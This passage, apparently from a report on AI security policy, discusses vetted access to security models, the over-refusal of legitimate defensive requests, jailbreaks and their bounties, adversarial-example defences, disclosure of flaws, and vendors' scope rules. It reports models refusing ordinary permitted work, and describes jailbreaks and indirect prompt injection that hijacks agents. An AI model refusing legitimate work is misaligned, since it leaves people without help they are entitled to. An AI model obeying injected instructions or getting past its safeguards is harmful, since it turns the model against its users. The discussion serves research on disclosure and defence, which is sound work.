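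Companies that could negotiate therefore got an exemption that monthly subscribers did not get. People whose details appear in someone else's requests are the least able to object. When a clerk pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot without the patient's agreement, the operator by default keeps a copy for at least a month, or longer if it opens a safety investigation.

### Vetted access for security work

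Some developers reserve their most capable models for customers they have checked. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* that advanced security tools should reach defenders widely but that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue, for most defenders, removes the outer filters from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work, which refuse fewer requests. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the ordinary filters "can also block legitimate defensive work".

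OpenAI measured how often each arrangement completed a set of advanced requests, such as linking several weaknesses into a working attack. The ordinary model completed 1.5%, the same model under Daybreak Blue 2.0%, and the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red 95.0%. Removing the filter under Daybreak Blue made almost no difference here because the model's own training still made it refuse, so a tester who needs this kind of help has to get into Daybreak Red. OpenAI chose these requests because they were risky, so the results are weak evidence of how often its models refuse everyday work.

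Applicants for Daybreak access have to prove their identity, describe their professional use and sign legal statements, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. OpenAI does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, according to its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*.

People who had passed the checks could still lose access without warning. On 19 August 2026 several users of OpenAI's forum wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that their approval had disappeared, in one case a day after it arrived. OpenAI replied that a "technical issue" had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify themselves again. Some then failed the new check. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held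 access for more than a month reported reapplying as OpenAI instructed and being told they were ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user wrote that the system blocked further attempts after three failures.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these accounts, and some of the users may have been ineligible for reasons they left out. But OpenAI confirmed the fault, and the posts all describe an accident followed by a process that nobody the users could reach had the power to correct, rather than a decision to expel particular researchers. A user had already complained in August 2025, in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, about handing over identity documents and then being refused with no reason and no way to appeal.

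### The people who handle the harmful text

A filter needs examples of what it should block, and somebody has to write or read them. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of *TIME* reported on workers in Kenya who labelled passages about child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a filter. The contractor Sama employed them for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. One worker told him of recurring visions after reading a passage. Sama ended the work months ahead of schedule.

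Red teaming, in which testers attack a system with permission, adds a different strain, because the testers write the abuse themselves. To find out whether a chatbot will help a child abuser, someone has to type as a child abuser would, perhaps for hours. Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that employers should treat testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They compare red teaming with acting, conflict photography and content moderation, and suggest borrowing the ways people in those jobs protect themselves. The comparison makes harm to testers plausible but does not show how common it is.

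Automation can take over part of this work. Sharma and colleagues used one language model to write the harmful examples for their filters and invent new attacks, and another to grade whether an answer gave dangerous detail. They still needed people to look for what automation had missed. Anthropic offered those 405 testers up to $15,000, depending on their success, so a tester could spend many hours on weapons questions and earn little. These testers chose the work. It is harder to say the same of the Kenyan workers, who were assigned their passages.

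### Who can avoid the friction

Developers argue that a filter can miss many harmful requests and still prevent the worst outcomes. Sharma and colleagues point out that an amateur trying to build a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row and cannot tell when one is wrong. If each question had a three in ten chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, his chance of getting answers to ten in a row would be about six in a million. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every question in a subject, removes that protection, so Anthropic's bounties concentrate on finding them. The protection also does little for victims of fraud, because a fraudster who wants one convincing bank letter needs to get past the filter only once.

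A successful jailbreak can still make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful methods to Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that reduce performance less. Operators can later check stored records for what the filter missed.

The argument for vetting users is based on what the models can do. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws, which an attacker could have combined, in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It says the model also found more than 400 flaws in the core of a widely used operating system. If those claims are right, giving the model to anyone who asks would also give it to people who would not report the flaws they found.

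Campbell and colleagues reply that the friction falls mainly on defenders. An attacker can choose a model that does not refuse, or download one whose weights are public and train the refusals out of it. Filters, records and identity checks then do not affect him. A defender inside a company usually has to use products her employer has approved. Her disadvantage grows when software agents do the work, because a person can rephrase a refused request, while an agent may simply fail and leave a system exposed.

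A restricted model's refusal hinders attackers when no open model can do the task, but it hinders only defenders when an open model can do it equally well. Many manuals explain how to harden a server, so it is hard to see how the models protected anyone by refusing 43.8% of the students' requests for such advice. There is a stronger case for restricting help with building a working attack from several unknown flaws, at least until open models catch up, and OpenAI expects such abilities to spread.

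Size also affects who can wait for approval. A well-funded criminal group can rent the hardware to run a large open model this week, while a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may apply for approval and hear nothing. OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits to lower defenders' costs, but credits do not help someone whose identity check has failed. Approved users also face more caution. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported in November that OpenAI had trained its newest security model to be more careful in judging what users intend, the same judgement that went against the students who said they had permission.

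## Whether to publish weaknesses or keep them secret

Someone who knows a filter's threshold and the examples it learned from can defeat it more easily, so operators prefer to keep such details private. Most security engineers distrust security by obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. They often cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". An army sooner or later loses a cipher device, or a clerk who understands it, so the only secret should be the key, a short setting that users can change quickly. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used".

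Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this tradition to AI. They accept that secrecy helps a little, since attackers need extra time to work out how a hidden system works. But they object to relying on it, because owners then feel safer than they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found their mistakes. Bruce Schneier, who later worked on the 2020 paper about the politics of adversarial machine learning, wrote in 2004 that software companies used to deny that bugs existed and leave them unfixed until researchers began to publish them routinely.

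Criminals can read published bug reports. Researchers who practise full disclosure accept that risk and publish everything immediately. Those who practise coordinated disclosure tell the owner privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Most security researchers now favour some version of this second approach, though they still argue about how long to wait. Hall and colleagues admit that much of this consensus is folklore, which the profession learned from experience and seldom wrote down.

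### Who finds a flaw first

In October 2026, Park and Park published *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, which presents what they believe is the first game-theoretic model of the question. Sunoo Park also worked on the paper with Hall, so the two papers are not independent opinions.

In the model, people search computer systems for flaws. Good searchers report what they find so the owner can fix it, and bad ones exploit or sell it. Searchers can examine an open system freely, but with a closed one they have to work out how it functions or risk a lawsuit. Each searcher picks one system, and the first to find a flaw there wins a reward. The reward tends to be larger for bad searchers, since criminals can earn far more from a serious flaw than companies pay for a report.

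When n people examine the same system, searcher i finds the flaw first with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / (w(s_1) + w(s_2) + … + w(s_n))

where s is a searcher's skill and w converts skill into a weight. With weights of 3 and 1, the better searcher wins three times in four. The expected gain is the reward multiplied by this probability, minus the cost of examining the system.

In an invented example, a good searcher and a bad searcher are equally skilled. A flaw is worth 2 to the good searcher and 10 to the bad one, and examining the closed system costs 3. If both search the open system, the bad searcher can expect half of 10, which is 5. If he searches the closed system alone, he is sure to find the flaw and keeps 10 − 3 = 7, so he goes there. The good searcher stays with the open system because she would lose money on the closed one even if she were certain to find its flaw (2 − 3 = −1).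 She reports the flaw in the open system, and he exploits the one in the closed system.

If the cost rises to 6, the bad searcher would keep only 4 from the closed system, which is less than the 5 he expects from the open one, where he beats the good searcher half the time. Only secrecy protects the closed system, because nobody else examines it. If a second good searcher of equal skill joins, the bad one's expected gain from the open system falls to a third of 10, or 3.3, and he goes back to the closed system, so secrecy protects it only while there are few searchers.

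Park and Park prove a similar result for two searchers who differ in skill and do not know each other's intentions. When the bad searcher's reward is at least twice the cost, the closed system is riskier if anybody finds its flaw. In the example, a reward of 10 meets that condition at a cost of 3 but not at a cost of 6.

Their main theorem covers many systems and many searchers, a share β of whom are bad. It applies to any equilibrium (a state in which no searcher would gain by choosing differently) where somebody examines a closed system. Weighted by the value of the systems, bad searchers then make more than β of the finds on closed systems and less than β on open ones. With enough searchers, a stronger result holds for every pair of one open and one closed system. A good searcher is more likely to be first on the open system than on the closed one, and the reverse is true for a bad searcher.

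This happens because the cost of examining a closed system deters people who expect to gain little from a find, and most of those are good searchers. If every system were open, that cost would disappear, and under the same assumptions bad searchers would make exactly β of the finds. Openness would therefore still have an advantage over secrecy if everybody adopted it.

The proof assumes that bad searchers tend to value a find more than good ones do, that the very highest valuations are more common among bad searchers, and that both kinds have the same range of skills. It also assumes that a closed system is worth its cost to somebody, so in the example no number of extra searchers would help if the cost were above 10.

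The number of searchers needed varies widely. Park and Park calculated upper limits on this number for a case with one open and one closed system, where a fifth of the searchers are bad. If good searchers value a find half as much as bad ones on average, 28 searchers or fewer are enough in every setting they tried. If good searchers value it 95% as much, the limit ranges from 15 to 4,303. They describe these limits as very conservative, and a popular chatbot has far more people testing it than these limits require. A model that one hospital trained for its own wards may have hardly any, and secrecy could work for it as it did in the example with two searchers.

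The theorem also requires that at least some good searchers can examine open systems for free. If everybody has to pay something, it can fail, although Park and Park expect the result to survive with realistic numbers. This matters for AI, because anyone can question a closed chatbot for a small fee, while examining a large open model closely means renting expensive hardware. On the other hand, the theorem assumes that good and bad searchers face the same costs. Threats of lawsuits and bans fall mainly on researchers who publish under their own names, and Hall and colleagues report that many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage such testing. Accounting for this difference would probably strengthen the case against secrecy.

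### Hidden gradients

Machine learning has had its own security by obscurity, which misled even the people who designed the defences. To alter an input efficiently, an attacker calculates the model's gradient, a list of how much a small change to each input value would raise or lower the score. Some defences make this list useless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways to do so. The defence can include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. It can add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it can repeat its calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

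The bank's fraud check shows why this does not remove the weakness. It turned each payment into 1,000 numbers with weights of 0.02 or −0.02, and a fraudster beat it by shifting every number by 0.1. Suppose the bank now rounds each number to the nearest whole number first. A tiny change to any one number usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the model looks immune. But a shift of 0.1 pushes about 100 of the numbers over a rounding boundary. Each of those moves by a whole unit and adds 0.02 to the total, so the total rises by about 2.0, the same as before the rounding.

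Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed a technique against each kind of hidden gradient. They tried these techniques on nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got round seven. Their paper came out in February, before the conference met.

Outsiders could test these defences so quickly because the designers had published them. If a company had sold one of the seven and kept its design secret, it could have truthfully said that standard attacks failed, and its customers would have had no way to learn that other attacks succeeded. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers state plainly which attacks a system withstands and which it does not. Critics can then test a definite claim, and users can see which risks they still bear.

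Exposing seven weak defences did not produce a strong one, however. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Carlini also co-wrote, argues that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small perturbations, despite a decade of considerable effort, and that the situation with language models is worse.

### Flaws that nobody can fix

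Park and Park treat a flaw as safe once a good searcher has found it. Suppose instead that f is the probability that a good searcher's report leads to a working fix before anyone exploits the flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose also that every flaw is found, and that bad searchers get there first on 10% of open systems and 30% of closed ones. If every unfixed flaw leads to an attack, the chance of an attack is 1 − 0.9f on an open system and 1 − 0.7f on a closed one.

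| Chance that a report leads to a fix | Attack on an open system | Attack on a closed system |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% | 65% |
| 20% | 82% | 86% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The advantage of openness is proportional to f, so it disappears when nobody can fix anything. The calculation also leaves out any harm from publication, which can give attackers a method they would never have found.

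For ordinary software, AI may already be lowering f. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than human developers can check and repair them, leaving a growing backlog. They think this would strengthen their result, because good searchers have less reason to look if nobody acts on their reports, and bad ones gain more if AI makes a flaw easier to exploit. But this argument concerns only who finds a flaw first, which matters less if the backlog keeps growing, and the model does not cover what happens after a discovery.

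There is still a case for publishing a flaw that has no fix, and Hall and colleagues illustrate it with the history of anonymous data. AOL, Netflix and others published records of what people had searched for or watched, believing that nobody could tell whose they were. Researchers then showed that they could identify people in such data, and nobody could take back the records. Specialists had warned of the danger earlier with little effect, and organisations became more reluctant to publish such data only after the demonstrations. The research also led to differential privacy. Publishing it may have harmed people whose records were already out, but it protected people whose records would have been released later.

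Other writers look to biosecurity, where a weakness may be in the human body and nobody can issue an update. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion, which builds on an essay by Jeff Kaufman, that AI may be more like biosecurity than computer security because its flaws are also hard to fix. On that view, governments would take more responsibility for handling those flaws.

It can also be hard to decide whom to tell. When a researcher finds a hole in a bank's website, she tells the bank. If she finds that a chatbot repeats patients' records from its training text, those affected include the developer, the hospital that held the records and the patients. The developer may want to keep the flaw secret while it works on a fix, but a patient may want to know at once. For flaws that a developer can fix, *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes public reference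 numbers, like those that software bugs already have, and a running record of which flaws the developer has dealt with. Customers could then check whether the version they use has the fix.

### The quarrel over attacking Glaze

In June 2024, an angry dispute broke out over a flaw in Glaze, a program that alters artists' pictures so that image generators learn the wrong style. Carlini and three other researchers had just shown that mimics could defeat it. Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago professor whose group made Glaze, criticised Carlini on a public chat server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao believes that Carlini doesn't care about improving security. Carlini replied on 24 June in *Why I attack*.

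He argues that how soon to publish depends on whether anybody can fix the flaw, and describes how he had handled earlier ones.

| Flaw | Who could fix it | When he published |
|---|---|---|
| Way to copy part of an OpenAI model | OpenAI | After OpenAI's fix |
| Leak of training data from ChatGPT | OpenAI | After 90 days |
| Cheap way to poison public image collections | The collections' owners | After their fix |
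| Schemes for encrypting private data sets | Nobody, for data already released | As soon as possible |
| Glaze | Nobody, for pictures already posted | Without waiting for a fix |
| His university's enrolment system | Nobody quickly, since its builders had left | Not until this post |

He published a flaw even after the owner had fixed it if it was an example of a wider problem, so that other people could avoid that problem. He also doubts that flaws stay secret. A week after he published a way to copy part of OpenAI's model, somebody else independently published the same discovery.

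The enrolment system shows that Carlini's decisions also depend on whether users can act on a warning. Students had to use the system, so a public warning would have helped only attackers. Artists who learn that Glaze is broken can keep their pictures offline or look for something better. Carlini argues that on each day of delay, artists might post pictures they wrongly believed were safe, and he concludes that publishing as early as possible was "strictly better".

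That is too strong, because some artists did lose by immediate publication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that artists had already posted 100,000 pictures with Glaze and were adding 2,000 a week. Waiting 90 days, or about 13 weeks, would have kept the method from casual copyists and given the posted pictures 1.3 million more picture-weeks of protection. It would also have added 26,000 pictures with broken protection. If a picture is worth copying for five years, those would face up to 6.8 million picture-weeks of exposure. On these figures, publishing at once is better if more than about a fifth of artists heed the warning, but the artists who had already posted lose 13 weeks of protection.

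Carlini's case for publishing is stronger if copyists could already get around the protections, and in his group's study ordinary image tools were often enough to do so. Keeping a weakness secret does little to protect artists if any competent mimic would discover it by accident. Secrecy might have stopped only beginners who would have given up after one bad result.

Carlini says his group sent the makers an early draft to check for mistakes, but did not give them time for a fix before publishing. A delay would have let the makers release their update together with the warning.

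Carlini's post discusses when to publish a weakness but not whether to release working code with the paper. A written description is enough to warn artists. Code mostly helps people who could not have written it themselves, though it also lets other researchers check the result and lets the defence's makers test their next version against it. A possible compromise is to publish the finding immediately but give the code only to the makers and other researchers at first. With Glaze, delaying the code's public release would probably have helped artists little because the tools involved were so common.

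Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, and says he has helped write more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than the rest of the field combined. His motive does not affect whether Glaze works. But if so few people do this testing, artists depend heavily on a handful of researchers' views about when to disclose weaknesses. Neither group could ask the hundreds of thousands of people who had downloaded the tool.

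### The claim that people will game the system

Operators also argue for keeping their systems' rules secret, not just their flaws. They say that people who know how a system judges them will change whatever it measures and get results they do not deserve. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) collects examples. The American tax authority hides both the program that helps choose which returns to audit and the score it gives each taxpayer, and judges have accepted that releasing the scores could help people avoid audits. Credit-scoring firms make the same argument. An FBI official stated in an affidavit that discussing the bureau's phone-tracking devices in court would let suspects learn to evade them.

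Cofone and Strandburg reply that people can game a system in only a narrow range of cases, and that three questions identify them:

- How closely does the thing measured match what the operator wants to know?
- How easily can people change it?
- If they change it, does the operator make a wrong decision?

Suppose a lender counts how often applicants have paid rent on time, which is hard to fake and closely related to whether they will repay a loan. Publishing this rule does good, because an applicant who learns of it and starts paying on time becomes a better customer. Suppose the lender also gives points for applying from an expensive phone. Publishing that rule would make it useless, because a bad risk could borrow a phone for an afternoon and get a loan. But people refused a loan because of their phones have a good reason to want the rule published.

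Tax audits are a harder case. If the authority announced that it audits everyone whose deductions exceed a fixed share of income, cheats would claim slightly less than that share. All three questions then favour keeping the exact figure secret, but not other information, such as how often the program picks out honest taxpayers or whether it picks out some groups more than others.

Cofone and Strandburg think that partial disclosure is often enough to hold an operator to account. They also point out that operators help to decide how easy their systems are to game, since they can measure something harder to fake instead of hiding a bad measure. Secrecy is usually cheaper for the operator, but it harms the people the system wrongly refuses.

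Their argument works best where people can affect a decision only by changing how they live, as in lending or insurance. It is weaker for the systems that adversarial examples target, because someone who sends a message to a spam filter or a request to a chatbot writes the whole input and can rewrite it in seconds. Hall and colleagues point out that AI developers in general build systems to score well on some measurable stand-in for their real aim, and that people tend to manipulate the measure once they know it. Unlike a cipher, a measure may therefore work less well once it is published. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research, but they still think that outsiders who want to check a system for bias need to see what it measures.

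The value of secrecy also depends on how often an attacker can try. According to *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), obscurity can help against a first attack, and where attackers do not learn from their own or other people's earlier attempts. A guard may question an intruder who fails at the office gate, so the landlord benefits from not announcing which camera checks for masks. A chatbot user can try again immediately and tell thousands of strangers what worked. A secret threshold therefore protects a filter for a shorter time, unless the operator keeps changing it as Kerckhoffs would have changed a key.

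### Keeping a test secret

Companies can also game disclosure by training their models on the questions in a published test. MLCommons, a consortium that produces standard AI tests, released one for jailbreaks in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 dangerous requests in eleven categories to eight models whose weights are public, then repeated the requests in forms altered by known jailbreak methods. The altered requests raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%.

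MLCommons published each model's overall grade and how much worse the model did under attack. It also published results for each category averaged over all models, the marking scheme, and the error rates of the automated judge. It withheld the altered requests, the code, the names of the jailbreaks, and each model's results by category.

Maple and colleagues give several reasons for the secrecy. Publishing the exact prompts would make misuse easier, particularly of models with public weights, because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. A developer could also train its model to refuse the published prompts, which would raise the model's score without making it safer. And since nobody can recall a published result, they judged every release by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

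The second reason applies even if no attacker reads the test. A school hides exam questions so that marks reflect what pupils know. This secrecy is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because MLCommons can replace a leaked prompt as an army replaces a leaked key. JailbreakBench, an earlier test, instead required people who submitted results to publish their prompts. Anyone can therefore repeat its measurements, but developers can also train on the prompts.

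The secrecy makes the results harder to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may be robust, may have misunderstood the altered requests, or may have reacted to the style of a jailbreak rather than its content, or that the automated judge may have made mistakes. Outside researchers would need the prompts and answers to tell which explanation is right. A charity that wants a chatbot for teenagers also cannot find out how a particular model answers questions about self-harm when someone tries to jailbreak it.

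In that last case the main obstacle is accuracy. The automated judge still makes too many mistakes, and each category has only 24 original requests, so each request counts for about four percentage points. MLCommons plans to publish each model's results by category once it can attach margins of error. It made separate decisions about the two most sensitive subjects. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish more than the average across models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish each model's result, because child-safety experts told it that organisations working against such abuse would use the figures.

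MLCommons reserves the full records for auditors and researchers it authorises. So far one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attacks, and employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write up the test. Reviewers with a commercial interest in the grades might still be honest, but a reader who doubts a grade has to trust reviewers chosen by the organisation that awarded it. MLCommons could remove much of that doubt, without publishing any prompts, by letting an independent body choose the reviewers.

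## What AI vendors accept as a reportable flaw

Coordinated disclosure requires a company willing to receive the report. Many companies that sell AI products give no address for reports, and others list kinds of flaw they will not consider. These lists affect who bears the consequences of a flaw. A company that accepts a report pays for the repair and may reward the finder. If it rules the flaw out of scope, the finder gets no reward and the company has not promised a repair, so the harm usually falls on people who use the product or are affected by its answers.

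### The path of a report

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a shop's chatbot reveal other customers' addresses. Her report goes through six steps.

1. She looks for a contact channel, such as an email address, or a form on HackerOne or Bugcrowd, platforms that handle reports for other companies.
2. She checks the scope list, which sets out the products and kinds of flaw that the company accepts.
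3. The company's staff try to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is, a step known as triage.
4. The company repairs the flaw or refuses to.
5. She gets paid if the company runs a bug bounty programme. A vulnerability disclosure programme accepts reports but pays nothing.
6. She and the company agree when she may publish.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and alone decides whether the flaw exists. It asks finders not to disclose anything until it gives written notice, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to agree on the timing.

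Anthropic's policy covers ordinary flaws in its websites and applications. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Anthropic asks people who find jailbreaks to email its safety team. It does not make clear whether the three-day promise or its promise not to sue covers their reports. By May 2026, Anthropic had moved its HackerOne disclosure programme into a bug bounty.

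### What 264 vendors accept

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, drawn from lists by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for a reporting channel on each company's website, on the bounty platforms and through search engines, and found none for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% ran unpaid disclosure programmes and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. The earliest policy change they found about AI flaws, made by Tripadvisor in December 2018, excluded its AI product.

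The table shows how often policies that named a kind of flaw accepted or excluded it. Hallucination means that a model presents something false as fact.

| Flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
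| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Each percentage is a share of the mentions of that flaw, not of the 264 companies. The nine acceptances of model extraction, for example, come from at most 3% of the companies. The counts are also small. If one company reversed its position on adversarial examples, the figure would fall from 80% to 60%. The paper's text sometimes gives slightly different percentages for harmful output and hallucination, but those in the table follow from its counts.

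A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has no AI clause in its policy but has fixed flaws that involved prompt injection. Piao and colleagues take this into account when they sort the companies into three profiles.

- The 46 "proactive" companies (17%) say how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain what they want. Another 29 mostly add AI products or flaws to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.
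- The 115 "silent" companies (44%) have a reporting channel but have not updated their policies for AI.
- The 103 "restrictive" companies (39%) have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The last label is a little harsh, because 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse reports. Someone who finds a flaw has nowhere to report it in either case, but a young company that has never thought about reports may be easier to persuade to accept them than one that has decided against them.

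Piao and colleagues found public information on rewards for AI flaws for 33 programmes. Twenty paid the same rates as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for an ordinary one.

Self-interest only partly explains which flaws companies accept. It fits their treatment of model extraction, which threatens their own property, and of hallucination, which mostly harms readers. But all nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were acceptances, although the victims are often customers. Companies also tend to accept flaws that are easy to verify. They can check whether an attacker obtained another customer's records, whereas people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful.

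### Complaints the lists leave out

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the companies, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Security attacks and models' lack of ability or reliability together accounted for 29% of the incidents.

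They also sorted 260 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. More than half dealt with attacks on the model itself, such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and extraction. Companies' lists therefore seem to match researchers' interests more closely than the public's complaints. But companies were slow to follow the research. The first academic extraction attack appeared in 2016, and no company explicitly accepted reports of extraction until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

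The database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably overcounts newsworthy insults and falsehoods and undercounts less visible break-ins. Companies may also have accepted extraction reports under general terms before 2023. Bounties are most useful for finding hidden flaws, whereas users notice a chatbot's insults without being paid to look. Piao and colleagues accordingly recommend separate channels for reports of harmful content, but do not insist that companies pay for such reports. They also recommend sharing data so that outsiders can study the harm.

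### The reasons for refusing

Eight companies excluded flaws because the finder could not show enough impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five said the problem was not reproducible, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

The phrase in the study's title comes from Google, which wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features" when explaining why it has a separate reward programme for abuse. Google was not simply refusing reports, but Piao and colleagues treat the phrase as typical of the reasons companies give for leaving harmful content out of scope. The reasoning is partly sound, because a chatbot that can write a convincing letter for a bank can write one for a fraudster. But customers and outside victims cannot remove a risk that is inherent in a feature. Only the company can change the feature, limit it or warn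 people about the risk, so it has more reason to collect reports.

In a July 2024 version of its Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI similarly argued that safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them on a separate form. Its later practice weakens that argument. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all five biological safety questions. OpenAI later made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Anthropic also pays for jailbreaks, but only those that defeat its Constitutional Classifiers.

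Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, dispute Google's claim that repairing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a defender has seen a few examples. This is an opinion article by people who find and report jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better reporting terms. Even so, the lack of a quick repair is a poor reason to exclude a flaw. Anthropic lists the lack of a quick repair as a possible reason to raise the severity rating in its draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

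The number of jailbreaks is a better reason to limit payment. According to Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024), many of the reports companies received described problems that did not scale, such as a hard-to-guess series of questions that tricked a model once. If a company paid $500 for every new wording that worked, and 2,000 people each sent in five a month, it would pay $5 million a month, perhaps for 10,000 versions of one weakness. Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids this expense but excludes the narrower ones that are enough to forge a bank letter.

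Google also says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is true if the user gets a chatbot to swear at him, but not if he gets it to forge a letter and sends that to someone else. Amazon similarly said that hallucinations have no clear impact on an application's security, but a patient who takes the wrong dose because of a false answer is harmed even if the application is secure.

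A company can reasonably require that a reported attack be reproducible, since staff cannot fix what they cannot observe. Because language models vary their answers, the company also has to choose how often the attack must work. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI (2026) requires a success rate of at least 50%. If 10,000 agents processed a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions, and the attack worked one time in five, it would hijack 2,000 agents but fall short of the threshold. If the threshold were based on the expected number of victims, that attack would count as serious.

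### Tesla and the road stickers

Vendors also refuse reports on the grounds that nobody would carry out the attack in real life. In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which describes its tests of Tesla's driver-assistance system. An adversarial example could turn on the windscreen wipers, and stickers on the road could make the car enter the lane for oncoming traffic. After breaking into the Autopilot system, the team could also steer the car with a wireless gamepad.

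Keen Lab published Tesla's replies on the same page. Tesla said it had fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad attack with updates in 2017 and 2018, before receiving the report. It called the wiper test, which used a television screen in front of the windscreen, "not a real-world situation". It said the stickers were "not a real-world concern", because a driver "can easily override Autopilot at any time" and should be ready to do so. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research.

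InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes a further reply from Tesla, which said the report "isn't eligible for an award through our bug bounty program" but praised the team's time, effort and skill. The Register's *FYI* (2019) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had also praised the team. Experts cited in FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* agreed that the sticker attack fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on self-driving vehicles.

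Tesla had a point that such an attack is unlikely, since somebody willing to lay stickers on a road to cause a crash could more simply leave an obstacle there. But its answer depends on the driver noticing the change and reacting. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 56 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to take over. People in the oncoming lane also bear the risk, though they never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

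Tesla's reply also treats the finding only as an attack. If a few stickers can mislead the car's lane detection, a badly repaired road might do so by accident, although Keen Lab's tests do not show how often that happens. Rewarding the report would have cost Tesla little compared with a crash, and the company could have accepted the report while giving the flaw a low priority.

### One report for several vendors

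A flaw in one language model often exists in others. Anthropic's policy asks anyone who finds such a flaw to report it separately to each affected company. In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues at Stanford and a dozen other institutions proposed a different system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the system's three parts.

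- Finders would use a standard report form and follow rules of good faith, such as doing no harm to users.
- Companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who keep to those rules.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every company affected and record what each company did about them.

The proposal covered more than security flaws. Stanford HAI's examples include hallucinations and racial bias in medical imaging, which most scope lists leave out.

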